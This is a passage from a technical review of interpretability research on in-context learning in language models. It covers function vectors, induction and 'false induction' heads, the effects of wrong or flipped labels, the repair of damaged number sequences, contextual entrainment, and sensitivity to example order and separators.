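The heads that gather information from the examples work differently from an induction head, which finds a match for the current token. If they attended to "Tokyo" because Japan resembles China, replacing their query or key vectors with ones from a different prompt should disrupt them. This replacement changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points on any of the five tasks.

How much the examples need to interact depends on both the task and the model. When the examples were kept separate, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 got 78% of capital cities right, compared with 90% for the full model. It got only 16% of capitalised words right. The experiments don't cover what the MLPs do with the information.

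### Adding up the examples

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples before it. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* tests the idea for function vectors, mainly in Gemma-2 2B. The paper computes a vector $v_i$ for each example by letting the last position attend only to that example and the query. It then fits the vector for the full prompt as a weighted sum:

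$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i$$

The weights depend on an example's place in the prompt but are the same for all prompts. The sum closely matched the real vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Adding the sums to prompts without examples had most of the effect of adding the real vectors.

Some of this agreement follows from how attention is computed, because a head's output is already a weighted sum over positions. The new finding is that fixed weights work across prompts. The sum does not imply that the model processes each example independently, because each $v_i$ can still include information from earlier examples.

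### When some examples are ambiguous

Fixed weights describe the process less well when some examples are more informative than others. Verbs such as "put" have the same present and past form, so an example like "put, put" fits both the past-tense task and plain copying. Bakalova and colleagues made seven of ten examples ambiguous in this way. The full model still got 95% right. With the examples kept separate, accuracy fell to 56%, and most errors were copies of the query. Restoring a larger set of links between examples, including some through the separators, brought accuracy back to about 90%.

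They considered two explanations. Clear examples might influence the ambiguous ones, so that "put, put" comes to stand for the past tense, or ambiguous examples might change how the model represents the clear ones. To test this, they replaced the key and value vectors that the last position received from one kind of example. Accuracy started at 90% and did not fall when they replaced the vectors of the ambiguous examples.

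Replacing the vectors of the clear examples reduced accuracy much more. Accuracy fell to 2% with vectors from prompts where every example was ambiguous, as expected, because nothing then showed the past tense. It fell to 46% with vectors from prompts where every example was clear. A clear example was therefore more useful when the model had processed it alongside ambiguous ones, which supports the second explanation.

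Bakalova and colleagues replaced keys and values together, so the drop could mean that the last position attended less to the clear examples or that it got less useful content from them. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* tests these explanations separately by combining query and key vectors from one run with value vectors from another. The most consistent gains came from the queries and keys, which determine attention, while the effect of the values varied.

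The same study measured how function-vector heads divide their attention among examples. On ordinary prompts, later examples got more attention than earlier ones, whatever they contained. When the prompt was long, links between examples spread the attention more evenly. On ambiguous prompts, the clear examples got more attention, and links between examples strengthened this effect.

These results count against an assumption in *Counting Hypothesis* (Lee and Vijayan, 2026) that examples contribute roughly equally to selecting a set of directions in the residual stream, such as one for geography. Lee and Vijayan accept that the contributions may not be equal in practice. Their evidence is that the states at separators and answers share components in models with at least 6 billion parameters, but this doesn't show that the models use those components to choose their answers.

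### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In each model they took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by Todd and colleagues' gain. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But heads in each set typically scored higher on the other set's measure than 90% to 95% of all heads.

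Because of this correlation, removing the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a second version of each ablation that left the top 2% of the other kind of head intact. They removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each.

In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, whereas removing function-vector heads while keeping induction heads still lowered it substantially. In Pythia-70M, the two kinds mattered about equally. Sabry and Belz's finding that accuracy falls without induction heads may therefore be partly due to removing heads that also act as function-vector heads.

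The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on answers to example prompts, which is close to what the ablations measure. They selected induction heads by their attention to repeated random tokens instead. They did most of the testing on tasks they hadn't used for selection, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

The loss-based measure that Olsson and colleagues used gave the opposite result. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, although the gap was smaller in larger models. The disagreement over which heads drive in-context learning is therefore largely about what "in-context learning" means.

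Induction heads also form earlier in training than function-vector heads, at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in the Pythia models, compared with around step 16,000. These times are approximate because Yin and Steinhardt examined only eight checkpoints. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the other direction.

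Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, so that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. But then it is hard to explain why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does so much harm.

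Şahin and colleagues' model with suppressed copying learned to name capitals with almost no strong induction heads, so forming these heads is probably not a necessary stage in learning the task.

### Writers and cancellers

Adding up the outputs of the top heads could suggest that heads sensitive to the task all favour the right answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, reports that some work against it in Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. The prompts had four examples, each with two numbers from 0 to 7 and a label:

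> 3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,

Here the label is A if the numbers add up to more than 7, so the answer is A. One family of rules used comparisons like this one, and another depended on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

Wang first picked out the heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the labels in the examples, and those with the largest direct contributions overall. He then made pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules, and patched each head's direct path to the output. Heads that moved the result at least 5% of the way towards the right answer are "writers", and heads that moved it at least 5% the other way are "cancellers". Across the three models and two rule families, he counted 54 writers and 27 cancellers, with some heads counted once in each family.

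On 500 new prompts per combination, zero-ablating the writers lowered the average logit difference by 0.25 to 0.99, and zero-ablating the cancellers raised it by 0.13 to 0.29. For Pythia-410M and the comparison rules, the changes were −0.25 and +0.29, and removing both groups together had almost no effect, so an experiment that only ablated them together would have missed both effects. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

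| Model and rules | Intact | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, comparison | 54.6 | 49.4 | 61.4 | 57.6 |
| 1B, comparison | 57.6 | 41.6 | 60.0 | 45.6 |
| 1.4B, comparison | 60.8 | 53.6 | 65.4 | 60.4 |
| 410M, divisibility | 55.6 | 54.8 | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| 1B, divisibility | 54.6 | 31.2 | 58.2 | 38.6 |
| 1.4B, divisibility | 56.2 | 55.6 | 59.8 | 50.4 |

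Removing the cancellers improved accuracy every time, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But these accuracies are low, and the labels may not be equally common. If every rule and every pair of numbers is equally likely, the condition is false for 61% of queries with the comparison rules and 71% with the divisibility rules. Always giving the label for "false" would then be at least as accurate as every intact model.

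Unless Wang balanced the labels, removing heads may have changed which label the model tends to give without changing how well it follows the rule. The 31.2% in the table is close to the 29% that a model would score by always giving the label for "true". Replacing the writers with their average output should also lower accuracy, but it raised accuracy on the divisibility rules in all three models. The patching experiment used to choose the heads is better evidence, because a head that always favours one label would have no effect there.

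Wang also removed the Pythia-410M groups on prompts with four examples of capitals or antonyms. Removing either rule family's cancellers raised the right capital's logit slightly, by 0.14 or 0.23 depending on the family. On antonyms, removing the comparison rules' cancellers lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, so that group helped on this task. Wang measured only the right answer's logit, so other words' logits may have moved by the same amount.

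Despite the paper's title, Wang didn't select the heads by Todd and colleagues' procedure, and it is unknown how much the two selections overlap. A head that consistently cancelled the right answer would rank near the bottom by average gain and never enter the function vector, but one that cancelled it on one task and helped on others could still enter.

### Uneven results across models

Function vectors and task vectors looked dependable in the original studies, which covered only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested vector methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. For function and task vectors, it used 11 tasks, including capitals, antonyms and translation, and measured how much of a model's accuracy with five examples a vector could restore on prompts without examples. The table gives the percentage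 of model and task combinations that passed each threshold.

| Method | Above 50% of five-example accuracy | Above 75% | Above 90% | Above 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because each result uses the layer that worked best. For the "best settings" row, Da Silva and colleagues also chose the number of heads that worked best and multiplied the vector by the factor that worked best. With only 50 test pairs per task for function vectors, some of these choices will have scored highest by chance.

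Function vectors worked poorly in many models for translating from English into another language. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters. Further training, such as instruction tuning, tended to improve results for function vectors and worsen them for task vectors.

A vector can fail even when the model has inferred the task from the examples. The information may be spread over more heads than the vector includes, or a single layer may be the wrong place to insert it. The first problem appeared in Mistral 7B, where the function vector for the capitals task had no effect until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and kept improving up to 512. The ten heads that were enough in GPT-J are therefore a poor guide to how widely the same information is spread in other models.

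Qwen-2.5-7B was a similar exception in Hu and colleagues' addition experiments. In Yin and Steinhardt's study, adding a function vector restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, but Pythia 2.8B was another exception. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that function vectors are stronger in models whose heads produce longer vectors relative to the model's size. Da Silva and colleagues compared design features such as the number of layers, the number of heads and vocabulary size, and found no pattern that explained which models the vectors work in.

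## What happens when the examples are corrupted

The heads that carry a task attend mainly to the answers in the examples, so wrong answers ought to lead the model astray. Often they do, but in some experiments randomly chosen answers worked almost as well as the right ones. Much depends on what the corruption destroys:

| Change | Example | What it destroys | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Poland : Tokyo, Japan : Warsaw, China : | the mapping from input to answer | the kind of answer, the layout |
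| Random numbers | 8 1 6 | the order | the kind of item |
| A few damaged members | 2 4 0 8 10 12 | part of the order | enough members to work out the step |
| Misspellings or stray words | Plonad : Warsaw, Japan : Tokyo, China : | the surface | the mapping |

Prompts like "8 1 6" have no right continuation, so researchers mainly pair them with intact prompts for activation patching. The other changes leave a right answer, and researchers can count how often the model still gives it. When the examples give wrong answers, however, "right" is ambiguous, because the model could complete the first prompt with "Beijing", which is correct about China, or follow the examples by naming some other capital.

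### Random labels

Most of the evidence on wrong answers in examples comes from classification, where the answer is one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six models, ranging from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, usually with 16 examples per prompt. They replaced each example's label with one drawn at random from the same set. Scores fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

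Other changes did more harm. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. Min and colleagues also ran each model in reverse, choosing the label that made the input most probable. Random words then lowered scores by at most 2 points, presumably because the model no longer had to produce a label. They concluded that examples mostly show the model the kind of input text, the possible labels and the layout of the prompt.

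Word tasks fit this account only partly. In Todd and colleagues' tests, GPT-J did much better with shuffled answers than with no examples, but it failed on most of the queries it had answered correctly with intact examples, so the pairing of inputs with answers also mattered.

The random-label test also makes labels look less important than they are. When a task has two labels, a random one is right half the time. With every label wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification, though it still did better than with no examples. Several of the models, including GPT-2 Large and GPT-J, also did no better than guessing on many classification datasets when they predicted labels in the ordinary way, even with the right labels in the examples, so wrong labels could hardly lower their scores.

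### Tasks where labels matter more

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) examines each task separately instead of averaging over all of them. For 17 datasets, it varies the percentage $s$ of examples with the right label and fits a line to the accuracy $y$:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

The average slope $\beta_1$ was 0.309, so going from all correct examples to all incorrect ones would lower the score by about 31 points. Slopes for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, the highest being for a set of hate-speech posts. On most tasks with slopes below 0.1, the models did little better than guessing.

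Some datasets have many more examples of one label than another, so making labels wrong also changes how often each label appears. With balanced examples on these datasets, the average slope was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

The same paper defines a ratio for how much of the benefit from examples depends on the labels being right:

$$\text{label effect} = \frac{y_{\text{right}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{right}} - y_{\text{none}}}$$

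The subscripts stand for right labels, random labels and no examples. If accuracy is 50% without examples, 80% with right labels and 65% with random ones, the ratio is 0.5. Both this ratio and the slope generally rose with model size from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to GPT-J (6 billion), then levelled off.

### Flipped labels and model size

Unlike random labels, consistently flipped labels, such as "negative" after every positive review, follow a rule, but it contradicts the meaning of the words. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that small models ignore such labels and rely on meaning, whereas large ones can follow them. The ability to learn labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar", also appeared mainly in larger models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning: Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels* (2025) treats the problem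 as a choice between the classifier a model would use with instructions alone and the one that the examples suggest.

Small models may be able to learn flipped labels to some extent. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) includes three models of 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters that are not pure transformers. On some tasks, all three got better at giving flipped labels as the number of examples grew, though models that use only attention heads to move information between positions improved the most. This shows that the examples had an effect, but a model can improve this way and still give the usual label most of the time. Larger models also have trouble with flipped labels. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), models from the LLaMa and Falcon families usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with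 normal ones, even with as many examples as the test allowed.

Models seem to depend more on labels when they have learned little about the answer in training. *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (2026) tested five models, three of them language models, on predicting properties of short protein fragments. In 22 of 25 combinations of model and task, flipping the labels did more harm than leaving out the examples. Min and colleagues had found the opposite, with models doing better with all-wrong labels than with no examples. A language model has already learned roughly what a positive review is, but it has probably learned nothing similar about most peptides.

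### Late heads that copy false answers

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for the point inside a model where wrong labels take effect. They tested eleven models, ranging in size from Pythia-410M to GPT-NeoX, on 14 classification datasets. In most experiments they permuted the labels, so every input in a given class had the same wrong label.

With 40 examples, permuting the labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 points, close to the 31 implied by the average slope in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*. Random labels lowered it by 15 points, and making half the labels wrong lowered it by 12. Some of the errors with permuted labels came from GPT-J following the permutation. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the label that the permutation called for about twice as often with 40 examples as at the start.

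Measured with the logit lens, GPT-J's early-layer predictions were equally accurate with right and wrong labels. The two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, and accuracy with wrong labels then fell from layer to layer. On all but one dataset, stopping after layer 16 gave better answers than running the whole model.

To find out which late components were responsible, Halawi and colleagues set the outputs of either the late attention heads or the late MLPs to zero. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

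| Model | Right labels | Permuted labels | Permuted, no late heads | Permuted, no late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 54.2 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 65.5 | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 61.7 | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

The late heads account for much of the damage in GPT-J and some of it in GPT-2 XL, but removing them didn't help GPT-NeoX. Permuted labels also hurt GPT-NeoX less than GPT-J, so size alone doesn't determine how strongly a model follows false examples.

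Halawi and colleagues then searched for individual heads that attend to the labels of examples from the same class as the query. For a query $x$ and examples $(x_i, y_i)$, they scored each head by

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{same class}} A(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{other class}} A(x, y_i)$$

where $A(x, y_i)$ is the attention weight from the end of the query to the label $y_i$, and $L$ is the number of labels. In a toy task where every vegetable had the label "sport", a high-scoring head at "beet" attended to the "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale".

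They call the top five heads in GPT-J false induction heads. These heads raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the right one, while the average difference for random sets of five heads was −0.04. Removing the five heads narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with right and wrong labels by an average of 38.9% across 14 datasets, which didn't include the toy task used to select the heads. Accuracy with right labels hardly changed. Removing all the late heads narrowed GPT-J's average gap from 28.1 to 16.9 points, or by 40%. Removing the five heads therefore seems to have about the same effect as removing the whole group, and both leave more than half the gap.

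The name "false induction head" is a little misleading, because copying the label of similar examples is useful whenever the labels are right. It may be the main way to do a task with arbitrary labels. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied such tasks in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They found upper-layer heads that match the query's class to the classes of the examples and copy the corresponding label. When the labels were meaningful words, heads of the same types produced the part of the score that followed the examples, while the part that followed word meaning came from elsewhere in the model.

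Flipped labels would then make these two influences conflict. Another result from Halawi and colleagues fits this account. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in incorrectly labelled film reviews, predictions from the middle layers were no longer better than chance, so the late heads had no correct answer to override.

Ye and colleagues warn that removing the copying heads to make a model more truthful could have side effects, because the heads that carry the extra 1 in "1+1=3" also help with legitimate tasks, such as a letter-shifting cipher. The circuit they describe also includes other groups of heads that help process false examples, which may be one reason removing five heads closes so little of the gap.

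### Number sequences with damaged members

Number sequences are easier to interpret than labels because a known rule determines the next number. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained two small transformers without MLPs, one with 4 layers and 1.75 million parameters and one with 10 layers and 4.01 million. They used 39,360 undamaged training sequences of 150 numbers each. Some sequences rose or fell by a constant step, some alternated between adding one amount and subtracting another, and in some the step grew by 1 each time.

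Garg and Beck then tested the models on new sequences of 40 to 140 numbers, in which they had replaced 10% to 90% of the numbers with zeros, with a number from within the sequence's range, or with numbers from outside it. They never replaced the last number. With zeros as replacements, the 10-layer model predicted the next number correctly in 94.9% of cases when 10% of the numbers were replaced, 67.0% at 30% and 22.6% at 50%.

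Garg and Beck call the recovery spontaneous because the models were never trained on damaged sequences. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly sets some internal values to zero, did expose the models to another kind of damage during training.

To trace the recovery, Garg and Beck patched states from the undamaged run into the damaged one and measured how much the right number's logit changed. At the first layer of the 10-layer model, patching a damaged position had about 20 times as large an effect as patching an intact one. By layers 3 to 4, patching an intact position had the larger effect, and in late layers nearly all the effect was at the last position. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same shift on text prompts, though the depth at which it happened varied by task.

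Much of this pattern would appear without any repair, although Garg and Beck describe it as a two-phase process of repair. Changing "China" to "Italy" in the capitals prompt produces a similar shift from the altered position to the last one, even though the model repairs nothing in that case. The measure also doesn't distinguish patches that raise the correct answer's logit from those that lower it. The experiment does show that most of the influence of the damaged positions has moved elsewhere by about layer 4.

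No single layer seems to be essential. Garg and Beck made all eight heads in one layer attend equally to every available position, so the layer could not favor some positions over others. At 30% damage, accuracy averaged 65.0% across the ten possible choices of layer, compared with 67.0% for the intact model. Only attention can combine information from different numbers in these models, so several layers must be able to do the same work.

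Garg and Beck also moved the last position's state from its undamaged value to its damaged one and made a first-order estimate of the change in the logit. The estimate was up to about eight times less accurate for failed recoveries than for successful ones. Attribution patching relies on the same kind of estimate, so it may be least reliable on prompts where the damage changes the answer.

Further training made the 10-layer model much more robust to damage. Garg and Beck finetuned it to predict the original numbers from sequences in which half the members were zeros. Before finetuning, accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of members were damaged. Afterward, it fell to that level only when 90% were damaged, and accuracy on undamaged sequences dropped only from 99.9% to 99.7%. Finetuning with heavier damage worked less well. When the finetuning sequences had 90% of their members damaged, accuracy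 on undamaged sequences fell to 60.0%.

### Why long sequences are easier to repair

If a sequence has a constant step, any two intact numbers are enough to work out the step and then the next number. A sequence of 40 numbers with half of them damaged still has 20 intact numbers, including about nine pairs of neighbours on average. Even at 90% damage, four intact numbers remain. So, at least for sequences with a constant step, a lack of information can't explain the original model's low accuracy at 50% damage, and finetuning could still help.

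The model also has to tell which numbers are intact. Damaging one number in a sequence of 40 changes at most two of the 39 steps between neighbours, so the correct step is still by far the most common. "1 2 3" has only two steps, and replacing the 2 with a 7 makes both wrong. Replacing the 1 instead gives "7 2 3", with steps of −5 and +1 and no way to tell which is correct. A model might still continue "7 2 3" with "4" because it has learned that 4 follows 3, but it would be counting as usual rather than recovering a damaged rule. Garg and Beck tested no sequence shorter than 40 numbers, so this comparison is based on arithmetic, not on their results.

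Their damage was also fairly easy to detect. Within each sequence, all replacements from inside the range had the same value, and zeros are even easier to recognise. A linear probe on the first layer's state at the last position distinguished sequences with zeros from clean ones almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on replacements from inside the range. The only replacements in the finetuning data were zeros, which a model could learn to skip without learning to recognise damage in general.

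With text, the pretrained models lost the most accuracy when Garg and Beck deleted words or replaced them with words like "the" and "of". Scrambling the letters inside words did less harm, and inserting irrelevant sentences did the least. A probe on the first layer's state could partly predict which prompts would fail. The 10% of prompts with the highest predicted risk contained 16% to 33% of the failures, depending on the model. These results combine all levels of damage, so the probe may mostly have detected how badly damaged a prompt was.

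### Words that merely appear in the prompt

The irrelevant sentences in Garg and Beck's tests were short statements like "Fish swim", which contain no plausible answer to the question. A stray word can do more harm when it could be the answer. Language models tend to give a word a higher score just because it appeared earlier in the prompt, an effect that Niu and colleagues named contextual entrainment in 2025. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured it as the change in a word's logit when some context precedes the query:

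$$\Delta_t = \text{logit}(t \mid \text{context}) - \text{logit}(t \mid \text{no context})$$

The tests covered seven Cerebras-GPT models, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and used questions about 47 relations. The table shows the average change for the misleading word in the smallest and largest models, with an example of each kind of context.

| Context before "The capital of Germany is" | Misleading word | 111M | 13B |
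|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | Munich | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | Paris | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Calculator. | Calculator | 0.82 | 1.97 |

A rise of 9.69 multiplies a word's odds against any word with an unchanged logit by about 16,000, while a rise of 2.30 multiplies them by about 10. The effect followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$\Delta = a N^{b}$$

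The exponent $b$ was −0.33 for false statements, −0.14 for related true statements, +0.09 for irrelevant sentences and +0.22 for random words. By this formula, a model ten times as large is about half as susceptible to a false statement but about 65% more susceptible to a random word. In Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, susceptibility also fell with size for false and related true statements and rose for irrelevant sentences and random words.

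Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying from the prompt and at suppressing information that conflicts with what they learned in training. They did not examine the models' components, and the contexts they tested differ in how much of the query they repeat as well as in meaning. The false statement repeats the query word for word, so an induction head would match the repeated text and promote "Munich", whereas a random word such as "Calculator." provides no match. The smallest model's strong response to false statements may therefore be ordinary induction, but the effect of random words needs another explanation.

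The results for false statements are compatible with the finding that larger models follow flipped labels more readily, because a list of consistently flipped labels shows a general rule and a single false statement about Germany doesn't. A higher logit also doesn't necessarily change the answer. "Calculator" is so unlikely as a capital that raising its logit by 1.97 will hardly ever make it the model's top prediction.

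A true example can weaken a model's preference for the right answer, just as a false statement can. In tests covering 19 relations, Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" and measured logit(Beijing) − logit(Tokyo) with and without the first sentence. In 75.5% of tests, the model preferred the right answer without the first sentence, and adding that sentence lowered the difference by at least 0.5. The average fall in those cases was 3.86.

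Their prompt is essentially the capitals prompt with one example. That example shows the model what kind of answer to give, but it can also mislead the model because it raises the score for "Tokyo" more than for "Beijing".

Zheng and Shi also searched for the 80 of the model's 1,024 heads whose removal best restored the difference, both across all relations and for each relation separately. Niu and colleagues had argued that such heads are largely specific to one relation, but the general set shared an average of 32.8 heads with each relation's own set, compared with 6.25 expected by chance. Of the 80 heads in the general set, 75 also appeared in at least one relation's set. This is weaker evidence of overlap, because about 63 would appear in at least one if the 19 sets were random.

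Removing the general set restored 146% of the lost difference on average, so the removal must do more than cancel the effect of the extra sentence. The model still completed ordinary relations nearly as well as before, and it did not get notably worse at simple tasks with examples, such as translation and spelling correction. Zheng and Shi repeated the main experiments on two 7-billion-parameter models but tested no smaller models.

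## Why the same task gets different answers in different formats

The prompts "Poland : Warsaw, Japan : Tokyo, China :" and "The capital city of China is" have the same correct answer, as does the first prompt with semicolons instead of commas or with Japan before Poland. A model may still get one of these right and another wrong, a variation researchers call prompt sensitivity. None of these prompts contains anything false, unlike a prompt with corrupted examples.

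### Order and layout

*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the best-known early measurements. Lu and colleagues (2022) found that reordering the same examples caused large swings in accuracy, and that the best order for one model was often not the best for another. Sclar and colleagues then varied the formatting of a set of written tasks and found differences in accuracy of up to 76 percentage points. That figure is a maximum, so it gives little indication of the typical effect. Order seems to matter much less for models that can take in hundreds of examples (Bertsch and colleagues, 2024).

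It isn't surprising that order has some effect. It determines which examples can influence which, and how much each one counts, since function-vector heads usually give later examples more attention. Suppose the signal for the task is a weighted sum, with weight $w_1$ for the first place in the prompt and $w_2$ for the second. Swapping examples $a$ and $b$ then changes the sum by

$$(w_1 v_b + w_2 v_a) - (w_1 v_a + w_2 v_b) = (w_1 - w_2)(v_b - v_a)$$

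where $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the examples' separate signals. The change is zero if both places have the same weight or both examples give the same signal. Swapping Poland and Japan should therefore matter little, while swapping "go, went" with the ambiguous "put, put" should matter more. The formula leaves out any influence of one example on another, which Gemma-2 2B needs for the capitals task, so real effects could be larger.

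### One character between examples

Su and colleagues changed only the character that separates one example from the next. They tried 30 separators, including the line break, the comma and "#", on three sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU (academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst separator for four instruction-tuned models.

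| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

The published summary gives a gap of 23.5 percentage points for Qwen on MMLU, but the full list of scores includes a lower score, 40.05% with "$", which makes the gap 25.0 points. The 70-billion-parameter model was no more robust overall than the 8-billion-parameter one.

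The gap between a model's best and worst scores can come from a single character used to separate the examples in the prompt. Gemma scored 65.0% on CommonsenseQA with a question mark between examples and between 79.0% and 81.4% with each of the other 29 separators. On ARC-Challenge, it scored 69.7% with a line break and between 59.2% and 61.8% with the other separators.

The other separators replace the line break between examples, so with "&", the next question starts on the same line as the previous answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.0% on MMLU with line breaks, 48.0% with exclamation marks and at most 43.7% with any other separator. Much of the sensitivity measured for this model therefore comes from running the examples together, which few people would do on purpose.

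Su and colleagues also claim that the choice of separator can put any model in first place. This is true if each model can use a different separator. When the three smaller models in the table all use the same separator, Qwen scores highest on MMLU for 25 separators, Gemma for five, and Llama-3.1-8B for none.

Separators also affect tasks that the model can only do by using the examples. In one test, Su and colleagues replaced the labels of a classification task with uninformative names like "class_00". The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on whether spaces or line breaks separated the examples. In another test, the model had to look up a key in a list of pairs, and accuracy ranged from 0% to 95%.

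They attribute the lookup result to line breaks steering the model's attention to the right key. As evidence, they scored each key by feature ablation, which removes part of the input and measures the change in the output. The right key scored 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces. This shows that the answer depended more on the right key, which is to be expected if the model answered correctly more often. It doesn't show where any attention head attended.

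Telling the model which separator to expect raised average scores, in one case from 29.9% to 57.8% (Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA), but did not reliably make scores more consistent across separators. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the best and worst separators grew from 29.1 to 46.4 points on CommonsenseQA and hardly changed on MMLU. For Qwen on MMLU, the gap shrank from 25.0 to 15.7 points.

The only results for a model of 3 billion parameters or fewer are very different. Su and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.2-3B on public instruction data, then tested all 30 separators on MMLU, and every score was between 57.0% and 58.1%. They report that randomly varying the separators during finetuning didn't make the model more robust, as they had hoped it would, but ordinary finetuning had left almost no sensitivity to remove. They give no scores for the model before finetuning, so it isn't clear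 whether finetuning made it robust or it was robust already.

### Does strict marking inflate the effect?

A model can give the right answer in a form that the marking doesn't accept. For example, GPT-2 Medium's reply "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" was counted as a failure. If one prompt format leads to full sentences and another to single words, strict marking will make this difference in style look like a difference in knowledge. Hua and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that rigid answer matching inflates measured sensitivity to the prompt.

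The objection probably applies to one of Su and colleagues' results. GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, scored 78.6% on MMLU with "@" between examples and 33.0% with "?", and averaged 69.3% over all separators. Guessing would score about 25%. For this model, they had to extract the answer from written text. The standard program could not parse the replies, so they wrote one that looks for a letter at the start of the reply or after a phrase such as "the answer is". If the question mark led GPT-4o to phrase its replies in some other way, the new program would mark many correct answers wrong.

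The results for the open models can't have this cause, because Su and colleagues scored those models from the probabilities of the answer options and had no text to interpret. The separators therefore change the relative probabilities of the options at the point where they are scored, sometimes by a lot. But this scoring assumes that the answer comes next. If the model is about to begin a sentence instead, the letters A to D may all be unlikely, and their ranking may not reflect what the model would eventually answer. These experiments don't show whether someone reading the complete replies would find differences of the same size.

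### Sensitivity as distance between internal states

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measures how much the log probability of the right next token changes between two prompts with the same meaning, which avoids having to mark the models' answers. The study tested 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-4B, with 12 templates for multiple-choice questions.

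They treat the part of the model after a chosen layer as a function of the hidden state $h$ at that layer. If the two prompts produce the states $h_0$ and $h_1$, a first-order Taylor expansion around $h_0$ gives

$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \;\approx\; \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \cdot \Delta h, \qquad \Delta h = h_1 - h_0$$

where $\pi(y \mid h)$ is the probability of token $y$. Attribution patching uses the same approximation. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the size of the estimated change is at most

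$$\lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

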